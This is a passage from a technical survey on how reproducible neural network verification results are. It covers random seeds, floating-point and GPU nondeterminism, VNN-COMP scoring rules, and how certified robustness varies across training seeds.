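Zhou and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN with five seeds on two networks from SoundnessBench. On one network, every verdict stayed the same. On the other, it found between 55.6% and 66.7% of the hidden counterexamples, depending on the seed, which is consistent with five or six out of nine. They attribute the variation to PGD's random starting points and call the results largely stable. One changed verdict is a small effect, but with only nine instances it moves the percentage by 11 points.

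The other experiment had a larger effect. FocusBranch checks whether a network's answer survives changes to a few pixels, and its developers compared it with an older tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP. In one part of the comparison, both tools ran without parallel processing on 70 MNIST images, with a cutoff of 30 minutes. The developers then repeated the run with the same settings:

| | Verified in the first run | Verified in the second run |
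|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 15 | 18 |
| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 18 | 12 |

The older tool verified three more instances than FocusBranch in the first run and six fewer in the second. If FocusBranch verified every instance that the older tool did in the second run, the tools differ on six instances, all in FocusBranch's favor, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03. A paper that contained only that run could have reported a significant lead for FocusBranch.

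A change of six instances is large if the instances vary independently. Even with 20 instances at $p = 0.5$, two runs would differ by six or more only about 8% of the time. Something may have slowed down many instances together, or the developers may have mentioned this case because it was unusual. The developers attribute the variation to timing noise. Both tools plan the search by measuring how long sample subproblems take, so when several plans look almost equally fast, tiny timing differences can change which one is chosen. A later version of FocusBranch smooths its estimates, and it chose the same plan every time in the developers' tests.

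Instances far from the cutoff are less likely to change result between runs. On the largest network in the same paper, with a cutoff of 3,600 seconds, FocusBranch verified eight of nine images. Seven took between 299 and 611 seconds, and the eighth took 3,146 seconds, which is close to the limit. The ninth timed out and may also have been close, since a timeout does not show how much longer a proof would have taken.

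Judging by their descriptions, larger comparisons have relied on single runs. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) tested eight verifiers on 79 networks with 100 images each. They describe using default settings and a limit of 3,600 seconds per attempt, but their setup does not mention repeated runs or seeds. Computing time is an obvious obstacle to repeating runs, since the study took about one GPU year and 16 CPU years. Ladner and colleagues' rules for VNN-COMP 2026 do not mention repeated runs either.

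Running each verifier only once also affects one of König and colleagues' main measures, the number of instances that only one verifier solves. Two copies of the same verifier with different seeds would appear to complement each other. If each copy solved each of eight instances with probability $p = 0.5$, it would on average solve two that the other missed. This effect is unlikely to explain their main finding, because some of the verifiers differed by hundreds of instances, but it could matter for verifiers that add only a few.

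### Fixed seeds and the best of several runs

A random seed determines a program's sequence of random numbers. If the program has no other source of chance, fixing the seed makes every run identical, which helps others reproduce a result or track down a bug. Fixing the seed doesn't change any $p_i$. In the example with eight uncertain instances, there are 256 possible patterns of success and failure, and a fixed seed selects the same one every time. That pattern may be a lucky one, and repeating the run with the same seed cannot reveal this. A fixed seed may also not be enough to make runs identical. FocusBranch sets a fixed seed for each instance by default, but that does not control the timing measurements.

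Using the same seed for an old and a new version of a verifier does not remove the problem, because almost any change to the code can alter the search. Lodi and Tramontani describe an experiment by Matteo Fischetti and Michele Monaci with 38 integer programs that had been difficult for the solver CPLEX. Fischetti and Monaci added a constraint that was always true, which changed only the order of the variables. CPLEX became faster with eight of the nine orders they tried, by 8% to 25%. The speedups occurred because Fischetti and Monaci had selected problems on which the original runs were slow, and some of those runs had been slow by chance.

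The same thing can happen when someone selects verification instances by a baseline's runtime. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark includes 18 instances on which α,β-CROWN had timed out. With another seed, α,β-CROWN might solve a few of them without any improvement to the method.

Reporting the best of several runs introduces a bias in the author's favour. In the example with a true mean of 60 solved instances, the expected best result is:

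| Runs | Expected best result | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 61.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 61.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 62.1 | 2.1 |

If one team reports the best of five runs and a rival with an equally good verifier reports a single run, the first team will report the better result about 74% of the time. If both reported a single run, the first team would be ahead 40% of the time and tied 20% of the time. Choosing a seed after trying several has the same effect, even if the paper states the seed.

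The bias is larger if an author counts an instance as solved when any run solves it. Five runs would then solve 7.75 of the eight uncertain instances on average, for a total of 63.75. This is a legitimate way to use a verifier, but it takes up to five times the computing time, so a fair comparison would give the rival five times the cutoff.

Picking the best run for each instance can reverse a ranking. Lodi and Tramontani cite tests of two commercial integer solvers on 87 problems. With default seeds, the geometric mean runtime was 43.7 seconds for Gurobi and 50.6 for CPLEX. Taking the fastest of five other seeds on each problem reduced the means to 30.1 seconds for Gurobi and 29.9 for CPLEX, which put CPLEX slightly ahead. These lower means exclude the time spent on the four slower runs for each problem.

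## How floating-point arithmetic and GPUs change results

Rounding may also keep a verifier from being repeatable, even with a fixed seed. Computers round the result of almost every addition and multiplication, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the operations. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the verdict when the number that decides it is close to zero.

### Three numbers in two orders

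Most networks use single precision, a 32-bit format that stores about seven significant decimal digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, but not the next one, so the computer rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216. Adding the same three numbers in two orders then gives two answers:

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 2^{24} - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1$$

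Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this sum to show that the result also depends on precision. Double precision, a 64-bit format with about 16 digits, gives 1 in both orders, but the same problem returns at $2^{53}$.

The scores inside an image classifier are much smaller than 16 million, so their rounding errors are smaller too. Near 10, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.000001 apart. A neuron may add up thousands of products, so adding them in a different order can easily change the sum by several times that gap.

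### How a GPU chooses the order

A GPU is a processor that does many calculations at once. The program it runs for one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, is called a kernel. *CoRun* (2026) explains that kernels split their input into tiles, process the tiles in parallel and then combine the partial results. To add eight numbers, two tiles would give $(a+b+c+d)+(e+f+g+h)$, while four tiles would give $((a+b)+(c+d))+((e+f)+(g+h))$. The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding.

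The number of tiles often depends on the batch size, the number of inputs the GPU processes together. With a single input, much of the GPU would otherwise sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum into more pieces. Many verifiers bound their subproblems in batches, so the same subproblem can get a slightly different bound depending on how many others share its batch. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026), part of the manual for a widely used neural network library, warns that the first result of a batched matrix multiplication may differ from the result of the same multiplication done alone.

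Atomic additions are another cause. Each thread adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on timing. According to *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), such additions are uncommon when modern language models generate text. Other programs may use them more, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists operations that are not deterministic on GPUs.

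cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural network operations, has an optional feature that times several convolution algorithms and keeps the fastest. If two are almost equally fast, timing noise can make cuDNN pick a different one in the next run, even on the same machine.

Some GPUs also reduce precision to save time. On Nvidia GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020, PyTorch by default runs convolutions in a mode called TF32, which uses only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa (the part of a number that holds its digits). Pixel values between 0.5 and 1 are then spaced about 0.0005 apart, which is a sixteenth of the common radius $\epsilon = 2/255$, and the rounding error is far larger than in ordinary single precision. Developers of a verifier can switch this mode off.

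### Repeated runs and different machines

Some of these causes change results between two runs on one machine, while others only do so between machines.

| Cause | Two runs on one machine | Two different machines |
|---|---|---|
| Threads finish in a different order (atomic additions) | can differ | can differ |
| A timing test picks another algorithm | can differ | can differ |
| Batch size | differs only if the program forms other batches | can differ, for example if memory limits the batch |
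| GPU model | same | can differ |
| Library version | same until someone updates it | can differ |

A given kernel usually returns identical results every time it runs on the same input. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) therefore argues against treating floating-point errors as independent random noise, since changing the batch size causes small but consistent differences. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), results on a single device are typically repeatable, but different GPU models may use different kernels, and matrix-multiplication units round differently from one generation to the next.

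Ten runs with identical results on one machine are no evidence that a run on another GPU would match them. For example, VNN-COMP lets entrants choose between a V100, which predates TF32, and an A10G, which supports it. With PyTorch's default settings, the same program would run its convolutions at different precisions on the two GPUs.

The effect can be large in language models. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements in which the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model varied by up to nine percentage points with the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation. That model used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, and each word it generates depends on the previous ones, so a small early difference can change everything after it. Verifiers mostly use 32 or 64 bits, and the effect on their verdicts should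 be much smaller, but nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for verifiers.

PyTorch has a deterministic mode, which replaces nondeterministic algorithms where it can and stops with an error where it cannot. Runs are then repeatable on one platform, device and software release, but PyTorch does not guarantee the same results on another. The mode is also often slower. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites one case in which matrix multiplication lost about 20% of its speed when the kernels kept the same order of operations at every batch size. If a verifier spent all its time on such multiplications, a 90-second instance would take about 112 seconds and miss a 100-second cutoff.

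### From a rounding error to another verdict

A rounding difference can change the sign of a lower bound on the margin. Suppose one GPU computes a bound of 0.0000004 and another computes −0.0000002. The positive bound proves the property. With the negative bound, an incomplete verifier leaves the instance unresolved, while a complete verifier splits the problem again and probably proves the property a little later.

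Differences in floating-point arithmetic should rarely change the sign of a single bound. If bounds were spread evenly between −5 and 5, and two machines differed by at most 0.00001, the sign could change for only two bounds in a million. A search with 16,383 subproblems would then have about a 3% chance of containing such a bound. The real chance may be higher, because a search keeps splitting until its bounds just pass zero, but most of these sign changes would require only one extra split.

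Rounding can also decide which of two neurons with almost equal scores the verifier splits first, which can change the runtime as much as a new random seed would. Moving a verifier to another GPU can therefore change how many instances it solves, even if every verdict it returns is correct.

Counterexamples are more fragile than proofs by branch and bound. An attack may stop as soon as the margin is negative, say at −0.0000003. The counterexample then lies almost on the boundary between two classes, and another machine may compute a margin of +0.0000002 for the same image. Continuing the attack until the margin is clearly negative would make the counterexample more robust, but in some instances no image has such a margin.

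### Two sets of results in 2025

The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 check a counterexample by running the network on it again in ONNX Runtime. While preparing their report, they found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. In November 2025, Wu told participants that the organisers would publish two sets of results (*Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, 2025). One requires an exact violation in the evaluation environment, and the other allows a tolerance of $10^{-6}$.

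Kaulen and colleagues give these figures for the main track. An "incorrect" result can also mean that a tool reported that a counterexample exists without supplying one.

| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, $10^{-6}$ | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1566.9 | 1600.0 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 1360.1 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 1218.5 | 0 | 2 |
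| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 55 | 437 |

NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and the other ranks stayed the same. None of nnenum's verdicts changed. NNV lost its points on CIFAR-100, where the organisers now counted 19 of its 190 proofs as wrong.

Each tool has the same number of counterexamples in both sets. The tolerance changed whether a counterexample could count against another tool's proof. On SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN received points for counterexamples on all 50 instances in both sets. With zero tolerance, NeuralSAT also received points for "proving" 12 of those instances, and CORA for 18. Every SoundnessBench instance has a counterexample by design, so all 30 proofs were wrong, and with the tolerance they were counted as errors.

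This explains NeuralSAT's lower score. It lost 84 points on SoundnessBench but gained 13.9 on two other benchmarks, because scores are relative to the best tool and the previous leaders on those benchmarks had lost points.

SobolBox's 382 additional errors all come from the sentence classification benchmark. SobolBox looks for violations by sampling inputs, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". It answered "verified" on 816 of the 1,080 instances, although α,β-CROWN and PyRAT each found 647 counterexamples. So most of the disputed answers were probably wrong under either rule, but with zero tolerance the organisers counted only 21 of them as errors.

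The correct verdict is less clear for PyRAT's two additional errors, which were on a benchmark about small camera movements. PyRAT's developers designed it to account for floating-point rounding, and nobody knows the benchmark's correct verdicts in advance. The properties might hold by less than a millionth, in which case the tolerance would cause a correct proof to be counted as an error.

Across all seven tools, 433 of 13,112 verdicts (3.3%) went from correct to incorrect. Excluding SobolBox, 51 of 11,673 (0.4%) did. These changes occurred in only four of the 16 benchmarks and nearly always affected one tool many times, so they do not behave like random noise that could be added to a standard error.

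### The rule for 2026

For 2026, the organisers replaced the tolerance with a stricter check. Ladner and colleagues explain that allowing small violations of the constraints changes the problem. A property that holds under the original constraints can fail under looser ones, so one tool could prove the original property while another refutes the looser version, and both could seem correct.

Under the new rule, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed reference environment, ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 on a CPU, and compare the output with the property. Suppose a counterexample needs a margin of zero or less:

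| Input | Margin in the reference run | Result | Can it overrule another tool's proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| within the constraints | −0.00002 | correct, full points | yes |
| within the constraints | +0.00003 | correct with tolerance, full points | no |
| within the constraints | +0.002 | not a valid counterexample | no |
| slightly outside the constraints | −0.00002 | not a valid counterexample | no |

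The middle class covers outputs that miss the property by up to $10^{-4}$. This limit is a hundred times the 2025 tolerance, but a counterexample in this class can no longer cause someone else's proof to be counted as an error.

Two tools can still receive points for opposite answers to the same instance, one for a proof and the other for a borderline counterexample. At least one of them must be wrong about the exact mathematical property. A paired comparison that uses only points would count the instance as solved by both, so anyone reusing the competition data should also compare the verdicts.

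The organisers acknowledge other limits. The reference run rounds its calculations, so it may differ from the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume. Counterexamples extremely close to the boundary can still change class depending on how the calculation is done. Fixing the software makes the decision reproducible for the competition but cannot provide "an implementation-independent notion of validity". The reference run also uses the CPU of whichever machine the entrant chose, so the processor can differ between entrants.

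Under this rule, the organisers recorded 955 incorrect results for Agate, an early prototype, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum and one for α,β-CROWN. The benchmarks and the checks both changed from 2025, so the increase for NeuralSAT and nnenum is not evidence that these tools became less reliable.

### Errors that repeated runs cannot reveal

Repeated runs can show that a verifier finds a proof only some of the time, for example in six runs out of ten. They may not reveal an error caused by ignoring rounding, because the verifier can return the same wrong proof in every run, with zero run-to-run variance.

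Testing more images does not correct a verifier's false proofs either; it only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Suppose a network is provably robust on 60% of images and a verifier wrongly reports another 2% as robust. With 100 images, a 95% confidence interval around 62% easily includes the true 60%. With 10,000 images, the interval runs from about 61% to 63% and excludes it.

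Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such errors deliberately. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that relies on the solver Gurobi, and networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to resist attacks. They first darkened an image until MIPVerify could still prove it robust but would have failed if the brightness factor were reduced by less than another $10^{-7}$. They then had the verifier find an image within the allowed radius of the darkened one that had nearly the smallest margin. They changed this new image by tiny random amounts, staying within the radius, until the real network misclassified it.

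They found such images for each of five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, two on CPUs and three on GPUs. Each version had its own rounding errors and needed its own search. These images are evidence that an attacker could exploit the verifier, but they provide little information about how often it errs on ordinary images, which are rarely so close to the boundary.

Many later verifiers account for their own rounding. Interval arithmetic, for example, rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the range always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness and show that it does not guarantee practical soundness, which concerns the output of the deployed network. In the three-number sum, a verifier that adds in the second order gets exactly 1, so its range is $[1, 1]$. If the deployed network adds in the first order, in single precision,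 it gets 0, which lies outside the range. Exact arithmetic would not have prevented this, because the verifier made no rounding error.

Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden switches that detect the precision or the order of additions and change the network's behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the output of some of these networks in the environment that triggered the switch. Someone would have to add such a switch maliciously, since ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. Still, a proof about the mathematical network applies to the deployed one only if rounding error cannot exceed the margin. A verifier could allow for this by requiring a bound somewhat above zero, if the maximum rounding error is known.

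Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on such code. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 instances written in C, from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The property being checked holds in 450 instances and fails in 462. The researchers established these answers in advance by construction, by finding counterexamples or by trying every possible 32-bit input.

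Rounding can break the mathematical properties of even simple functions. SoftSign, which computes $x/(1+|x|)$, should never decrease as $x$ grows, but in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.00000286. Of the benchmark's 58 properties of standard mathematical functions, 16 fail in floating-point arithmetic.

On average, the eight verifiers gave a correct verdict on 11% of instances and an incorrect one on 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. Results varied widely between tools. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit code for the mathematical functions, in case missing definitions were the problem, but performance hardly improved. The eight verifiers are designed for general C code, so their error rates do not apply to the specialised verifiers in VNN-COMP.

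The researchers could measure the 3% only because they knew the right answers. VNN-COMP has two benchmarks with known answers, SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU. The latter is a set of 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. The organisers plan to explore using these answers directly instead of relying on other tools' counterexamples. Doing so in 2025 would have exposed the 30 wrong proofs on SoundnessBench at any tolerance.

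## How much results vary between networks trained with different seeds

Retraining a network can change its certified fraction far more than rounding usually does. Training typically starts from random weights and goes through the training images in random order, and the training seed determines both. So two seeds give two different networks, even if the data, architecture and training method are the same.

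### When the training seed matters

The training seed adds no uncertainty when two verifiers run on one fixed network, because both attempt the same proofs. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) ran the verifiers MN-BAB and OVAL on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at $\epsilon = 2/255$. One verifier succeeded where the other failed on only 15 images, so their certified fractions can differ by at most 0.15 percentage points. Retraining the network might change both fractions by more than that, but it wouldn't change which verifier did better on the original network.

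The seed matters if someone expects a verifier's lead over another to carry over to other networks. Differences between training methods show most clearly how much that lead can depend on the network. On a CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained with interval bound propagation (IBP), MN-BAB certified 56.0% of images and simple interval bounds certified 54.2%. On a network trained with MTL-IBP, the figures were 64.4% and 0.6%. Changing only the seed should affect the gap much less, but measuring how much less requires results from more than one seed.

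Seed variation most directly affects comparisons of training methods. If method A produces one network with a certified fraction of 62% and method B produces one with 60%, method B might have had the higher fraction with different seeds.

### Ten networks per dataset

Le and Cao trained ten small ResNets (networks in which some connections skip layers) on each of two datasets, without any technique for making them robust. The datasets were MNIST and Mars Frost, a collection from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory of images of the Martian surface with and without frost. They reduced the Mars Frost images to the size of MNIST digits. For each network, they ran α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test inputs with a five-minute cutoff.

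On MNIST, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.057 points for accuracy and 20.5 to 28.9 points for the certified fraction, depending on the radius. The largest gap in certified fraction between two networks was 83 points. On Mars Frost, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and 4.9 to 11.8 points for the certified fraction.

Accuracy varied less between networks than certified fractions did, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network once it reached a fixed test accuracy, 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on Mars Frost. Networks that reached the threshold sooner also trained for less time, which may have affected their robustness, but the spread in certified fractions is still real.

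They also checked whether seeds that gave more proofs on some images did so on others. They counted the proofs for each network on the first 50 inputs and on the last 50, and calculated the correlation between the two counts across the ten networks. The correlation was 0.966 to 0.989 on MNIST, but 0.311 to 0.834 on Mars Frost. They conclude that a network with an unusually high certified fraction on one test set may not keep its advantage on another.

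### Separating whole networks from single images

A new seed can change the certified fraction in two ways. It can make the whole network more or less robust, or it can change the verdicts on individual images, some for the better and some for the worse. If the changes to individual images are independent of each other, the variance between networks on a fixed list of $n$ images is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sigma_{\text{net}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{img}}^2}{n}$$

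Here $\sigma_{\text{net}}$ measures how much results shift across whole networks, and $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ measures how much they change on single images. Verifying more images shrinks only the $\sigma_{\text{img}}$ term.

The half-split correlations give a rough estimate of each part. A shift of the whole network affects both halves, while a change to a single image affects only the half containing it. If $r$ is the correlation between the halves, whole-network shifts account for a share $2r/(1+r)$ of the full list's variance. The last two columns below show the resulting estimates from Le and Cao's figures, as standard deviations in percentage points.

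| Dataset and radius | Average certified fraction | Standard deviation | Half-split correlation | From whole networks | From single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.989 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.986 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| MNIST, 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.966 | 20.3 | 2.7 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.834 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.416 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
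| Mars Frost, 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.311 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.455 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.576 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Mars Frost, 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.733 | 10.9 | 4.6 |

On MNIST, almost all the variation comes from differences between networks. With a million test images, the standard deviation at radius 0.007 would still be about 29 points.

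The Mars Frost results are less clear. At radius 0.0005, if each verdict independently had a 67.5% chance of being a proof, the binomial standard deviation for 100 images would be 4.7 points, barely below the observed 4.9. But 4.7 is the maximum for this kind of noise, because images that every network certifies, or that none does, add no variation. The positive correlation between the halves also suggests that some of the observed variation comes from overall differences between networks.

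The low correlations are weak evidence that lucky seeds fail to generalise. With only ten networks, an approximate 95% interval for the correlation of 0.311 runs from −0.40 to 0.79. Noise from single images also lowers a correlation when each half has only 50 images. If the estimates in the table are right, the 0.311 correlation would rise to about 0.9 with 1,000 images in each half. More test data would therefore probably make it much easier to tell which Mars Frost networks are better, although Le and Cao expect it to help little. They are right about the spread between MNIST networks.

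The standard deviations are uncertain too. If certified fractions were normally distributed across seeds, the 95% interval for a standard deviation from ten seeds would run from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. On Mars Frost, this gives 8 to 22 points at radius 0.0009 and 4 to 11 at 0.0008, so the apparent jump between the two radii may be partly chance. On MNIST at 0.007, the lower limit is 20 points, which is still a very large spread. The upper limit would be 53, which is impossible for the standard deviation of a percentage, so the normal assumption is poor there.

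### Networks trained to be certifiable

Seeds matter much less in Mao and colleagues' experiments with certified training, which includes bounds on the network's output, or approximations of them, in the training loss so that the trained network is easier to verify. They trained a seven-layer network with six certified training methods, using three seeds for each method and setting, and evaluated the networks on test sets of 10,000 images.

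| Dataset and radius | Average certified fraction, by method | Standard deviation between seeds, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.2–98.5% | 0.03–0.10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.6–93.9% | 0.05–0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.3–64.0% | 0.09–0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 32.5–35.3% | 0.18–0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.9–27.5% | 0.19–0.42 |

With only three seeds per method, the true standard deviation for any one method could be anywhere from about half the estimate to six times it. Pooling the six methods narrows this range. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the pooled standard deviation is 0.42 points, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.70 if all the methods vary equally.

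Even this small spread makes some comparisons inconclusive. At 8/255, five of the six methods average between 34.9% and 35.3%, and three seeds are too few to rank them. At 2/255, the methods MTL-IBP and STAPS are effectively tied, averaging 64.00% and 63.96%. The gap between SABR (63.62%) and TAPS (61.37%) is about 16 standard errors, so the choice of seeds is very unlikely to explain it.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) ran a check with ten seeds in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, using IBP training at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

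| Dataset and network | Average certified fraction | Standard deviation | Figure in the main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 70.7% | 2.45 | 74.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.1% | 0.56 | 86.8% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 41.5% | 1.82 | 40.4% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 51.3% | 0.86 | 52.0% |

Both of IBP's MNIST figures in the main comparison were the best of the ten seeds. Jovanović and colleagues say this is to be expected, because they had tuned the training settings on that seed. The choice of seed affects at least the comparison on the fully connected network, where IBP led its closest rival by 74.0% to 70.5% but averages only 70.7% over ten seeds. The rival's figure comes from a single run and may also be too high, so either method could be ahead, or they could be level. On the convolutional network, the closest rival's 83.7% is more than four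 standard deviations below IBP's average.

Certified training can also be unstable. In another experiment, Jovanović and colleagues loosened the bounds they used in training. With slight loosening, the standard deviation over four seeds was 0.3 to 0.6 points. One version with much looser bounds averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points. When its bounds were loosened further, every run ended at 11.3%, about what a network gets on MNIST by classifying every image as a 1. The 22.1-point standard deviation probably arose because only some runs had collapsed in this way.

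### Why the results differ so much

Training method is probably the main reason. A neuron is unstable if it is active for some of the allowed images and inactive for others. Unstable neurons make bounds looser, and branch and bound may have to split on them. *Certified Training* (2022), which introduced SABR, reports that on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 1.2% of neurons were unstable after IBP training, 3.7% after SABR training, and 65.5% after adversarial training, which uses attacks but no bounds. Mao and colleagues generally found even more instability after ordinary training, which Le and Cao used.

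When many neurons are unstable, the certified fraction depends heavily on how much the verifier can finish before the time limit. Mao and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.1 and could not change its prediction on 98.97% of test images, but MN-BAB could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Le and Cao do not separate counterexamples from timeouts among their unproved instances, so the spread in their results may partly reflect differences in how hard the networks are to verify.

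The variation between networks also depends heavily on the radius. On MNIST, Le and Cao's average certified fraction falls from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. If one network had 81.6% of images certified at 0.007, it would be 27 points above the average at that radius, or nearly one standard deviation, even though its advantage in radius is only 0.001. The same advantage would barely change the certified fraction at a radius where almost every image is certified, or almost none.

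Certified training makes this curve much flatter. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the training method CROWN-IBP, one MNIST network has a certified fraction of 95.9% at radius 0.2, 93.0% at 0.3 and 87.4% at 0.4. Changing a radius of 0.3 by a seventh would change the certified fraction by only one or two points.

The number of test images explains another part of the difference. Mao and colleagues compared six networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one per training method. Of the 10,000 images, all six networks certified the same 4,311, none certified another 2,350, and some but not all certified the remaining 3,339. If these disagreements were independent across images, they would produce a standard deviation between networks of about 0.27 points on 10,000 images and 2.7 points on 100. These figures probably overstate the variation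 between seeds, because networks trained with different methods should disagree more than networks that differ only in their seed. Still, testing on 100 images could bring the CIFAR-10 figures fairly close to the lower Mars Frost figures.

The MNIST figures would still differ. The same calculation gives 0.9 points on 100 images for six certifiably trained MNIST networks at radius 0.3, while Le and Cao found 20 to 29 points.

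### Do these results cast doubt on published gains?

Le and Cao compared their standard deviations with the largest gain reported in each of the 11 papers they surveyed. These gains range from 2.04 to 9.85 points, all smaller than the highest standard deviations on MNIST (28.9) and Mars Frost (11.8). Le and Cao conclude that such gains are likely unconvincing.

They tested this with a chi-squared test of whether the true standard deviation exceeds a given value. For Mars Frost, they found that it significantly exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain (p = 0.046), but not 9.85 (p = 0.17). The test used the highest standard deviation from six radii, and correcting for that choice could raise the first p-value to as much as 0.27. At the other five radii, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 gains are larger than 6.3.

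A standard deviation between networks is also the wrong yardstick for a gain. If each method has $k$ seeds and the standard deviation between seeds is $s$, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

With one seed per method, a gain must exceed about $2.8s$ to be significant, where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With 20 seeds per method and $s = 6$ points, the standard error of the difference between the two means is 1.9 points, so a gain of 5 points would be significant even though it is smaller than $s$.

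The value of $s$ has to come from the kind of network being studied. Le and Cao measured it on ordinarily trained networks, but most of the surveyed papers study networks designed or trained for certification. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021), for example, improves the training of an architecture that limits how much a change in the input can alter the output, which makes certificates easy to compute. Other papers in the survey use randomized smoothing, where the certificate applies to a smoothed version of the network rather than the network itself. The spread on ordinary ResNets shows that seeds can matter a great deal, but not how much they matter for these networks.

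*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, one of the 11 papers, gives no confidence intervals, but its appendix reports averages and standard deviations over five runs for ten small MNIST networks. Across four radii, the standard deviations of the certified fraction range from 0.008 to 0.9 points. The survey lists a gain of 9.85 points for this paper, the largest it lists. The five-run results do not cover the paper's larger networks or CIFAR-10, but they make it less plausible that seeds alone explain a gain of that size.

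Mao and colleagues' results allow a more direct check for SABR. The survey lists a gain of 7.26 points, which matches SABR's lead over a method called IBP-R on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. IBP-R was not the strongest earlier method at that radius, so the next table compares SABR with the best earlier certified training method listed in *Certified Training*. The table leaves out SortNet, a special network architecture with higher certified fractions than the earlier methods in the table in all four settings. At 8/255, SortNet reached 40.39%, also well above SABR. The last column gives the standard error of SABR's lead with one seed per method, based on the spread Mao and colleagues found.

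| Dataset and radius | SABR | Best earlier training method | Lead | Standard error from seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.22% | 97.95% (IBP) | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.40% | 93.10% (IBP) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.13% | 34.97% (IBP) | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 20.46% | 17.93% (CROWN-IBP) | 2.53 | 0.47 |

At 8/255, the lead over IBP is well within the variation between seeds, so Le and Cao's suspicion is justified there, but not for the 7.26 points they list. On TinyImageNet, variation between seeds is unlikely to explain the lead. The standard errors are rough because each is based on three seeds per method. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers also tended to run three seeds and report only the best. This overstates the average by about 0.85 standard deviations, or roughly 0.4 points for CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

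A lead can also disappear for reasons unrelated to seeds, which running more seeds with the original settings would not reveal. SABR had led CROWN-IBP by 2.53 points on TinyImageNet, but after Mao and colleagues corrected problems in existing code and tuned every method carefully, it trailed by 0.55 points, averaging 21.14% to CROWN-IBP's 21.69%.

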